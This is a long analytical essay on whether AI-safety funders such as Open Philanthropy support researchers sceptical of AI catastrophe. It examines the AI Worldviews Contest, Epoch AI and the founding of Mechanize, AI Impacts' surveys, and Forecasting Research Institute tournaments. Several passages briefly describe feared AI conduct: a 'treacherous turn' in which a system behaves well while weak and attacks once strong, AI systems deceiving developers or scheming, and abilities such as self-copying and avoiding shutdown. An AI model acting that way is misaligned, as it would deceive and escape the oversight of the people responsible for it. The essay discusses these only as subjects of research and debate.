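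The last winner, Bates, made a statistical argument for lower risk in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates divided the path to catastrophe into six necessary steps and surveyed 42 people about the probability of each. Uncertainty about such steps can make the risk likely to be well below its average. For example, if there were two steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible combinations would give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk would probably be below 10%, even though the average is 25%. Using the survey answers, Bates found that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%, and gave 1.6% as a best estimate.

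Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, objected that the headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. A funder that multiplies probabilities by stakes does need the average, because the rare high-risk cases account for most of the expected harm. Bates had written the essay for the Future Fund, which had offered $1.5 million for getting the fund's own estimate below 3%. Open Philanthropy paid $25,000 for the essay and didn't require its judges to believe the number.

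### Openness or a cheap gesture

When a forum user asked how much the winning entries had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that staff held a variety of opinions and that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the staff, who had been looking for the best challenges to their own position. Another user asked whether any entry had changed any judge's mind, and how, but nobody from Open Philanthropy answered in that discussion.

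Schukraft's reply seems inconsistent with the scoring, under which an entry that changed no judge's beliefs should have received at most 3.3 points out of ten. The winners may have had low scores, they may have shifted some beliefs slightly, or the judges may have given credit for a strong case that didn't convince them. Schukraft wrote in the announcement that judges sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, which suggests the last explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained that almost nobody could use the results without knowing which points the judges valued.

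There is still good evidence of openness. People who put the risk at 5% or more gave money and prestige to essays with estimates of 1.6% and less than 1%, and passed over entries that would have supported more alarm, such as Marius Hobbhahn's case for expecting AI sooner. The choice also drew criticism from Stein-Perlman, who thought several of the winning essays were weak and feared that people would defer to them because of Open Philanthropy's high status. A funder that wanted only to look tolerant could have avoided that criticism by giving one of the six prizes to a doubter.

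The sums were small, however. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records a payment about 0.6% as large as Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to Redwood Research. The prizes average about $1,670 per entry across all 135 entries, and entrants had to do the work before they knew whether they would be paid. A researcher who doubts AI catastrophe can't plan a career around such prizes the way they could around a grant or a salary.

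Schukraft didn't name any grant that the contest had changed, but accepting the winners' arguments might not have changed many grants. Bates wrote that most efforts to reduce the risk that were worth funding before the essay would still be worth funding after it. This fits Berger's argument for the AI programme, which holds even if the probability of catastrophe is low.

Wheaton's essay is a better test because he said his conclusion should change which safety research people prioritise. Redwood is known for methods of controlling AI systems that may be trying to deceive their developers, so the size of the grant it later received suggests that Wheaton did not persuade the funder's staff, or that newer evidence outweighed his argument.

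A funder can consider criticism without being persuaded by it. When the Future Fund announced its prize, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that Beckstead's estimates relied on Open Philanthropy reports that outside experts had already reviewed, sometimes very critically. One reviewer, the economist Dietrich Vollrath, had put the chance of explosive growth at roughly zero. Nostalgebraist asked why new critics should expect to succeed when the earlier reviews had so little effect.

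Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, answered that he had responded to every review and that some reviewers who disagreed with him had praised his work. That is a reasonable defence, and readers can judge it from his published replies. The contest judges did not give a comparable explanation of why each winning essay had left their views mostly unchanged.

The contest is therefore evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff were willing to reward arguments for low risk. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a complete outsider, because Pope, Wheaton and Bates all wrote for the online forums that safety researchers read, and Bates had already entered an effective altruism contest for criticism.

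### What came after the contest

Two of the winners had university posts by 2025. Basil Halperin was an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia when he discussed interest rates and AI on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in the episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025). The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, yet it broadcast an argument that AI might come later than its supporters fear. Cohen, who had entered the contest from Oxford, moved to the University of California, Berkeley, and kept working on the dangers of advanced AI. Neither appointment is evidence that safety funders paid for further sceptical work.

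In March 2023 Schukraft told Thorstad that Open Philanthropy's staff were also working on a separate project with "smart people who disagree with us about AI risk", which he hoped would identify the main points in dispute. That description closely matches a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, which brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. Sceptics in a study like this can give their reasons without having to convince a funder's judges that their essay is the best.

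## Epoch AI and the staff who left to found Mechanize

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, has had funding from the safety-aligned Coefficient Giving since its first months, whereas the contest winners each received a single payment. The grants total almost $48 million. Epoch's director became more sceptical of AI risk while running it, and in April 2025 several of his colleagues left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Coefficient Giving kept funding Epoch while people there publicly disagreed with it, though it may have been paying for their data and only tolerating their opinions.

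### What Epoch does and who pays for it

Seven researchers launched Epoch in 2022 to study trends in machine learning and to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They had already published figures on how much computing power went into training more than 100 AI models. Epoch now also tracks AI chips, uses satellite images and permits to follow data centre construction, and writes benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. It provides most of this work for free.

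Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that staff were split on whether advancing AI would benefit society and that the organisation was neutral. Epoch makes no policy recommendations. It will take on a project that speeds AI up or slows it down, as long as the main purpose is to improve public understanding.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, shows nine grants from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving made the first six when it was still called Open Philanthropy.

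| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 or February 2025 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
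| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* mentions research on machine learning trends and forecasts of transformative AI, and lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's description of the April 2023 grant adds the economic effects of advanced AI. Both descriptions are short, and Open Philanthropy does not ask Epoch in either one to reduce the risk directly or take any position on how large it is.

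Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the $4.1 million grant to February 2025, while Epoch's list dates it to April 2024. Epoch's accounts fit the earlier date better. Epoch AI (2026) reported raising $10.3 million in 2025, and the other donations on its list for that year come to nearly $10 million, so adding $4.1 million would exceed that total. Good Ventures may have recorded the award long after the two sides agreed on it. The difference matters because much of the public evidence of disagreement at Epoch comes from the months between the two dates.

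Epoch also earns money from clients. It carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, when it had 21 full-time staff and spent $5 million. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the European Union's AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch names them but doesn't publish what each one paid. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

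Most of Epoch's donations still come from Coefficient. If the $10.3 million Epoch raised in 2025 includes the whole April grant, Coefficient supplied about five-sixths of it. The only other donor listed for 2026 is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $646,000 in two payments, so about 98% of the listed money came from Coefficient. Several people at Epoch still voiced unwelcome opinions, even though depending so heavily on one funder gave them a good reason not to.

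### How the views of its people changed

In its early days, Epoch looked much like part of the AI safety community. It announced itself on an effective altruism forum, described Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator, and had an Open Philanthropy researcher, Tom Davidson, as an adviser. When a forum user worried that publishing trends might encourage companies to build larger models, a team member replied that they had dropped a project or cut details from an article at least three times over such concerns. The same person thought that people in AI safety had become too secretive and that talk of scaling was unlikely to push companies much further.

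In April 2025, after the departures, Sevilla wrote that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that "as I learned more and the situation unfolded I have become more skeptical". He said he had tried to be open about this, but he had changed his mind often and explaining each change took time. He also stressed that his opinions were not Epoch's, and that having a "plurality of views" on the staff helped Epoch work out what would happen.

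His position is hard to classify. He gave a 15% probability that AI would be bad for humans on balance. He was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but he worried about concentration of power and about people gradually losing influence. He wanted AI to develop faster so that people could benefit sooner, and he opposed export controls. He said he would personally refuse a hundred-year delay in AI even if it cut the 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it cut the risk a hundredfold, and he added that the decision should not be his alone.

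A figure of 15% is within the range given by the judges of Open Philanthropy's essay contest, 5% to 50%, although they were estimating a narrower and worse outcome. Sevilla doubts one well-known route to catastrophe and disagrees with many safety researchers about speed, but he does not think the danger is negligible.

Matthew Barnett, an Epoch researcher, disagreed with the funders more deeply. In December 2024, commenting on a post by Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog), he called himself sceptical of existential risk from AI. When another user pointed out that his probabilities were close to the community median, Barnett agreed but said his underlying beliefs and values were very different. He was "largely comfortable with human disempowerment", and thought that preferring human control for its own sake was an arbitrary bias towards our species. He would also accept a noticeable increase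 in risk for faster progress.

Barnett disputed the standard argument as well as the values behind it. One common fear is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Barnett thought it more likely that no single system would ever be that strong. He also argued that judging an action is usually easier than producing it, so people could supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, then use it to supervise a smarter one, and so on. A critic replied that researchers had tested such a chain and found that it helped with chess puzzles but not with training a chatbot's reward model, which scores its answers.

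Barnett debated Ege Erdil, another Epoch researcher, in the Epoch AI podcast episode *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Barnett placed himself much closer than Erdil to people who expect rapid change, and Erdil proposed comparing their forecasts by asking when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. One listener, who also rejected the usual arguments for AI risk, thought the pair came close to openly mocking those arguments by the last hour. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch and its associate director, made a similar case with Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

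These three were optimists, or close to it, and they agreed with the funder that AI would be enormously important. Epoch's history is therefore little evidence of how a funder would treat someone who thinks the technology is mostly hype.

### The departure and the charge of betrayal

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. According to Epoch, Besiroglu and three other employees left for the new company. Mechanize planned to build tests, training data and simulated workplaces in which AI systems could learn to do whole jobs by trial and error. Its stated aim was to fully automate the economy as soon as possible.

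TechCrunch reported in *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) that after the announcement, people on X attacked both Mechanize's mission and what it implied about Epoch. One of Epoch's directors joked about getting "a comms crisis" for a birthday. Much of the general criticism was about jobs, while people who care about AI safety complained that safety money had trained and paid a team that was now going to speed AI up.

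Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". A forum user defended the accusation, saying that Barnett had taken money from people who wanted to slow AI down and was using the results to speed it up. Another critic of Mechanize objected that the funders had paid to understand trends in AI, and the user corrected the comment.

Barnett answered that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and redirected it. The company had separate funding, he said, and did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. He thought it absurd that a former employee should owe lasting loyalty to the opinions of his old employer's donors. Some readers noticed that the word "meaningful" allowed for some use, but nobody in the discussion produced evidence that he was wrong.

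Mechanize clearly got some benefit from Epoch. Its founders had spent years there learning about AI trends at a donor's expense, and had built reputations that must have helped them with investors. While still at Epoch, they had also published their argument that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, and Barnett described the company as a bet on that view. Epoch had itself piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, which is close to what Mechanize set out to build. A critic suspected that the founders had started on the company's products while at Epoch, but looked for proof and found none. Sevilla later wrote that Epoch might negotiate a fair price when staff want to make money from work they did there.

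The same grants also helped to produce Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's founders, left to start it, and the funders would like it much better than Mechanize. Anyone who counts Mechanize as a harm of funding Epoch ought to count Apollo as a benefit.

Defenders of the founders also said that Epoch had never promised to share its funders' beliefs. Barnett had never joined the cause he was said to have betrayed, and he had argued against slowing AI, at length and under his own name, for at least two and a half years. One commenter wrote that if the funders had been worried about what Epoch's employees believed, it was partly up to them to ask.

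I find little in the public record to contradict this, but the misunderstanding was not entirely the critics' fault.

Epoch had raised money on an effective altruism forum in 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. Outsiders were also confused about what Epoch was. Dyos (2025) called it an AI governance institution in the Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Sevilla published a full statement of Epoch's neutrality only in June 2025, seven weeks after Mechanize launched.

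Another critic thought the worst damage was to trust. Funders who want forecasting groups with varied opinions would now have to worry that some staff might use what they learned to speed up AI. That could hurt researchers who doubt AI catastrophe but don't want to start a company. The episode also set off an argument about whether safety groups should hire for shared values.

Sevilla stayed at Epoch but was also criticized. He had written on X that he cared about his friends and family benefiting from AI, and that for his older relatives it could matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in ten years or twenty. Forum users complained that he was putting his own family ahead of everyone else. One reply was that nobody would have minded if he had wanted to slow AI down to protect his family. The reply is plausible, and it suggests that doubters can keep their funding but lose the goodwill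 of colleagues, a loss that doesn't appear in grant records.

### Whether a change of mind calls for a refund

One forum user raised a more careful objection, which did not assume anyone had lied. In early 2023, Epoch had asked for $6.07 million to cover October 2023 to September 2025. It may have described itself accurately then, but if its views later moved away from those of its donors, it could have ended up spending their money on an outlook they would not have chosen to support.

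The user compared this to a progressive campaign group that decides to become moderate, which generally shouldn't spend progressives' donations on promoting its new position. By the same reasoning, Epoch might have a moral duty to return unspent money or pass it on to another charity if a donor wouldn't have paid for such a long period in advance knowing how Epoch's views would change.

The sum at stake was probably modest. Epoch had budgeted $3.42 million for the final year, and about five and a half months of that year remained when Mechanize launched. If Epoch had followed that budget exactly, around $1.6 million would have been left.

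The user admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because Epoch's shift was smaller and its donors had arguably received the forecasts and data they paid for. The second difference seems decisive, because donors to a campaign group pay it to promote certain opinions and no longer get that if its opinions change. Open Philanthropy paid for research on the pace of AI progress, which Epoch kept supplying. A refund would be easier to justify if Epoch had stopped publishing inconvenient data or had begun using the grant to campaign for faster AI.

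Another user asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had recently decided to concentrate on AI, should also repay its earlier donors. Its main funder may well have approved of the change, but smaller donors who cared about global poverty might not have. Few charities could plan ahead if they had to repay donors after every honest change of direction.

The rule is meant to protect donors, but it would also discourage honesty in the organisations that funders rely on to find out whether they are right. Suppose a research group with $2 million in the bank concludes that AI is less dangerous than it had thought. If the group must return the money once it announces this, its director has a strong reason to say nothing until the money is spent.

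Coefficient, the largest donor, evidently did not feel cheated for long, since it gave Epoch $26 million in 2026, when it certainly knew about the change. That weakens the refund argument, which assumes that Coefficient would have refused to pay if it had known.

### The money from OpenAI

Epoch did mislead people by omission in a different matter. OpenAI had commissioned and paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch told only the contributors who explicitly asked. The funding became widely known in January 2025. Sevilla later called the limited disclosure a mistake. He also acknowledged that people trusted OpenAI's FrontierMath scores less because no other AI company had access to the problems.

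Mathematicians who wrote those problems had no chance to decide whether they wanted to help OpenAI. The donors who were upset about Mechanize were in a better position, because they could read Barnett's published opinions. Epoch promised to tell all future contributors who was paying, and it now publishes a list of its funders and clients.

After the dispute, Open Philanthropy still gave Epoch $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, partly by holding a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians did on a subset of the problems, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*.

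### What the funder knew when it paid

The early grants are poor evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund doubters. In June 2022 Epoch was a new group with close links to the funder, and Sevilla says he had not yet become more sceptical. Barnett was probably arguing against a slowdown by the time of the April 2023 grant, but he was not one of Epoch's founders, and a grant investigator might reasonably have ignored one researcher's opinions.

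For the $4.1 million grant, the answer depends on when Open Philanthropy decided to make it, which is disputed. If it decided in February 2025, Barnett had set out his views two months earlier, in a discussion that a senior Open Philanthropy employee had started, and Sevilla had said publicly in January that slowing AI down would be a mistake. If it decided in April 2024, neither had made these statements yet.

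The $8.5 million grant dates from the month Mechanize launched, but Epoch doesn't give the exact date, so the award may have come before or after the uproar. Coefficient's investigations usually take one to three months, which suggests that its staff had done most of the work on the grant before the launch. By then Epoch had released the debate between Barnett and Erdil, so Coefficient could easily have known what several of Epoch's senior people thought, though it may not have known that they were about to leave.

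This doubt does not apply to the later support. In October 2025, six months after the departure, Coefficient Giving told potential donors that Epoch was one of its AI grantmaking successes. Coefficient Giving's staff praised Epoch's "rigorous, public-facing analysis" and wrote that companies often had little commercial reason to produce such data. The funder's three grants to Epoch in 2026 total nearly twice what it had given Epoch up to March 2025.

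By 2026, however, the most outspoken doubters had left Epoch. Coefficient was funding a group led by Sevilla, whose views are milder than Barnett's. The group's four-person board included Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who had both worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy. The grants show that a director can publicly become more sceptical, favour faster AI and keep his funding, but Coefficient might not have given $22.7 million to an Epoch run by the founders of Mechanize.

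Epoch was also hard to replace. Sevilla wrote that he knew of no other organisation in its niche, and Coefficient needed its research. Muehlhauser told Epoch that its reports were a frequent source of numbers for an analysis of AI timelines that would inform Coefficient's grantmaking. A doubter whose work was easier to replace would have less protection.

### Paying for data and paying for doubt

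People who disagree about AI risk can use the same data. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and may kill everyone, relied heavily on Epoch's work. Sevilla pointed this out while disagreeing with the scenario's outlook. A policy researcher in Washington told Epoch that "all camps" trusted it. A donor who is worried about AI can sensibly fund such an organisation, whatever its staff believe, as long as their beliefs don't distort the figures.

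Coefficient deserves some credit for that judgement. It used the researchers' numbers in its own planning, which takes more trust than tolerating a dissenting blog post. It could have decided instead that people who wanted faster AI would slant their research, or that their data would mainly help AI companies.

But Epoch's figures rarely conflict with the funder's main beliefs. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch found that companies could probably overcome each of the obstacles it examined to building ever larger AI systems until 2030. Its economic model shows how automation could lead to explosive growth. Results like these support the claims that powerful AI is coming soon and will matter enormously. They don't settle whether it will be dangerous, which is where Barnett and Sevilla disagree with many safety researchers.

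Open Philanthropy gave Epoch general support, which a grantee can spend as it sees fit. Epoch used its podcast and newsletter to publish its researchers' personal opinions, including those of Barnett and Erdil. Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay for some arguments against its own position, though it hadn't asked for them.

Only one of the nine grants was explicitly for examining such beliefs. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $188,558, about 0.4% of the total, for "worldview investigations", the funder's term for research into the assumptions behind its own priorities. Open Philanthropy described the grant in one sentence, without specifying which assumptions Epoch would investigate.

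## AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute

Epoch mainly measures how fast AI is improving. Two other groups with safety-aligned funders have studied how dangerous AI is likely to be, which bears more directly on what those funders believe. AI Impacts has looked for weaknesses in the argument for AI catastrophe and surveyed AI researchers about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asks skilled forecasters and specialists to estimate the probability of disasters. Both groups have published findings that count against the standard case for AI catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy gave both more money afterwards.

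### Who paid for AI Impacts

Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts to study questions such as when AI will match human abilities and whether progress will be sudden. The table combines grants from Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022) with an earlier grant that Longterm Wiki records.

| Date | Open Philanthropy's grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | General support |
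| 2018 | $100,000 | General support over two years |
| November 2020 | $50,000 | General support |
| June 2022 | $364,893 | General support |
| After June 2022 | $345,000 | Survey of AI researchers |
| 2023 | $620,000 | General support over two years |

These add up to about $1.5 million. Until mid-2022, other donors had given more. EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* lists over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $250,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $75,000 from EA Funds by July 2022. Open Philanthropy's June 2022 grant was twice as large as everything it had previously given the group. Almost all the known donors were worried about AI, so AI Impacts would have had few other sources of money if those donors had disliked its work.

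The group's current status is less clear. AI Impacts says on its donations page that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest and most pessimistic organisations in AI safety, now carries out any new AI Impacts work. The general support that began in 2023 has presumably run out. Katja Grace describes AI Impacts on her website as a long-running project.

### A study of sudden progress and a list of objections

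Some arguments for catastrophe depend on AI leaping ahead before anyone can react. To find out how common such leaps are, Grace's team examined 38 measures of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events clearly pushed some measure forward by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

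An average measure had a jump of this size about once in a thousand years, or roughly a 5% chance over fifty years. The true rate is probably lower, because the team picked measures that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI measures, for chess and image recognition, contained a substantial jump. These findings support the view that AI will advance gradually, but Grace also wrote that large jumps were more common than she used to think.

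Open Philanthropy's two-year grant from 2018 was probably running out when the study appeared in April 2020, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had begun to contribute. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy gave $50,000, about as much as one year of the previous grant, so its staff apparently neither punished nor rewarded the result.

Grace challenged the standard case more directly in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which AI Impacts (2022) advertised as "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk." The classic argument is that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that most of those goals will be terrible for people, and that the systems will be able to take control. Grace objected to every step. She argued that useful systems might follow learned routines without trying to maximise anything, and that they might learn human values as well as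 they have learned to draw faces, which almost never lack a nose. Greater intelligence might not bring control, since elephants are smarter than gnats but do not control them. She added that much the same argument would prove that large companies are about to destroy humanity.

Despite these gaps, Grace thought AI was a reasonable thing to worry about, though she could not see how anyone would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. She expected that some of the gaps could be filled, and Jenner and Treutlein soon tried to fill them point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). Grace doubts the standard argument, but does not clearly doubt that AI is dangerous.

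The essay is dated 31 August 2022, two months after Open Philanthropy's largest grant to the group so far, and appeared on the group's blog in October. Open Philanthropy could have expected such an essay, because in March Grace (2022) had told potential job applicants that it would be valuable to show that AI risk is not severe, since people could then work on other important problems.

AI Impacts lost the FTX Future Fund as a donor that autumn only because FTX collapsed, and its other donors kept giving. Open Philanthropy then made its grants for general support and the survey, and Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* records another $341,000 from Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute through a 2023 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace had long worked among these funders, so an unknown critic with the same sixteen objections might have fared worse.

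### The opposite charge, that the money bought alarm

In January 2024 AI Impacts published the largest survey of AI researchers so far, with 2,778 respondents. Half of them put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more, and newspapers reported this widely. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers complained that the results leaned towards alarm and that AI Impacts' funders might be the reason.

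Open Philanthropy had given $345,000 specifically for an expert survey on progress in AI, apparently this one, or about $124 for each person who answered. The journalist mentioned it only as a donor to AI Impacts in general. A funder can influence such a project without interfering with the data, by choosing to pay for a survey about extinction rather than one about surveillance or lost jobs.

Critics objected mainly to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said many were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all AI researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the organisers asked about extinction without specifying how it would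 happen.

Wording can affect the answers. When researchers asked the general public about existential risk in two ways, the median answer was 5% one way and 1 in 15 million the other. AI specialists may be less suggestible, but few have a considered number in mind when surveyed. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk.

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take the survey, and roughly one in seven responded. Worried researchers may have been keener to take part. Dietterich declined after reading the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also declined, saying she seldom answers strangers' emails asking for more work. She objected too that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The survey therefore lacks answers from some of the people most likely to reject its premise, for reasons unrelated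 to money.

Grace replied that accusations of belonging to effective altruism were probably hard to prevent. On bias about the subject itself, she pointed to her essay on why AI might not drive humanity extinct, which she considered one of the best pieces on that question. She said she did not know what all her colleagues believed, and that their views varied more than outsiders assumed. She also thought there should be at least one survey of researchers' opinions on extinction, though not to the exclusion of other concerns.

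Her essay is good evidence that she was not trying to create alarm, but it does not resolve Dietterich's complaint, because someone with balanced opinions can still write a leading question. A better test would be to give the same researchers several versions of the question and compare their answers.

### Low estimates from good forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute collects opinions differently. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters. From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes.

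Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they revised their forecasts after seeing another team's arguments. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations as well as accuracy, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring". Each person also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and scored well if those predictions were right. The idea is that people who understand others' reasoning well may also be better judges of the question.

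The organisers defined human extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates of the chance that AI causes it.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimates were awkward for the standard case and hard to dismiss, because the forecasters had spent months discussing the arguments with specialists and had unusually good records on other subjects. They still thought a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was about twice as likely this century as an AI catastrophe of that size. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

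The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk don't seem to come only from expecting AI to develop slowly, though this is a common explanation. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and their median for 2200 was 3%. The 1% and 3% figures are below the essay contest judges' range of 5% to 50%, although the judges were estimating a broader outcome than extinction.

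The experts who gave the higher figures were hardly a neutral sample of AI researchers, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People with high reciprocal scores also tended to give lower estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median estimate was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. But that group had only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage on these scores came from predicting one another, which may just mean that they knew each other well.

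When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they imagined allocating $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything yet. Neither group's estimates were an argument for cutting AI safety budgets, and a funder who reasons as Berger does could accept the superforecasters' number and keep making the same grants.

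Later events made the superforecasters less credible on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 shorter-term questions that could be checked by mid-2025, and reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. AI was an exception. Both groups underestimated how quickly language models would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters did so by more. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had on average assigned a probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, and experts 24.6%.

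This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about when powerful AI will arrive. It is a weaker reason to doubt them about whether such AI will kill people, since someone can badly misjudge how fast a technology will develop and still be right about its dangers.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy awarded the institute $75,000, alongside its essay prizes, for the write-up of this tournament. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview" and said Open Philanthropy had provided no funding specifically for the tournament.

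However, Open Philanthropy had already paid for planning work by Tetlock in October 2021, according to its *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*, and in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million for the institute over three years. The December grants came after the forecasting had ended but seven months before the institute published the report. They are good evidence of tolerance only if Open Philanthropy's staff had seen early results, and it isn't known whether they had.

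The next large award is more informative because the tournament report and the institute's first follow-up were public by February 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records $10.08 million over three years, 60% more than in the previous period, partly for research on how to estimate existential risks. With several smaller grants, the total comes to about $17.8 million. The prize is less than half a percent of that, so the grants are better evidence of how Open Philanthropy treats inconvenient findings.

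The institute's funders feared that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous information, so the organisers left the topic out of the main tournament and asked about it in a separate survey afterwards. Funders therefore had some say over the questions in this case, which is the kind of influence that critics of the AI Impacts survey suspected, although the restriction had nothing to do with AI or with suppressing doubt.

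### Why the two camps did not converge

Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a project to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the two groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

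The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the project, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the gap between the groups, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

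Differing expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour before believing in it, whereas the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so evidence that would sway one side often wouldn't sway the other.

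Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at most economically useful mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

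The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high. The sceptics rejected the urgency of the standard case, but most would not have dismissed the whole subject.

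A commenter on the institute's summary thought the outcome should embarrass the worried side. The commenter reasoned that if a long argument about the future fails to move intelligent people with good records, it is probably not strong enough to believe. The commenter also argued that people in AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history. The worried group could answer that superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions about politics and economics, where assuming slow change usually works. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) later presented the research in a peer-reviewed journal on risk.

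Open Philanthropy's staff and people in effective altruism recommended the worried specialists, which was a sensible way to find strong advocates for the funder's position. However, the 20% and 0.12% figures should be read with some caution because they are the opinions of groups chosen for being worried and doubtful, respectively.

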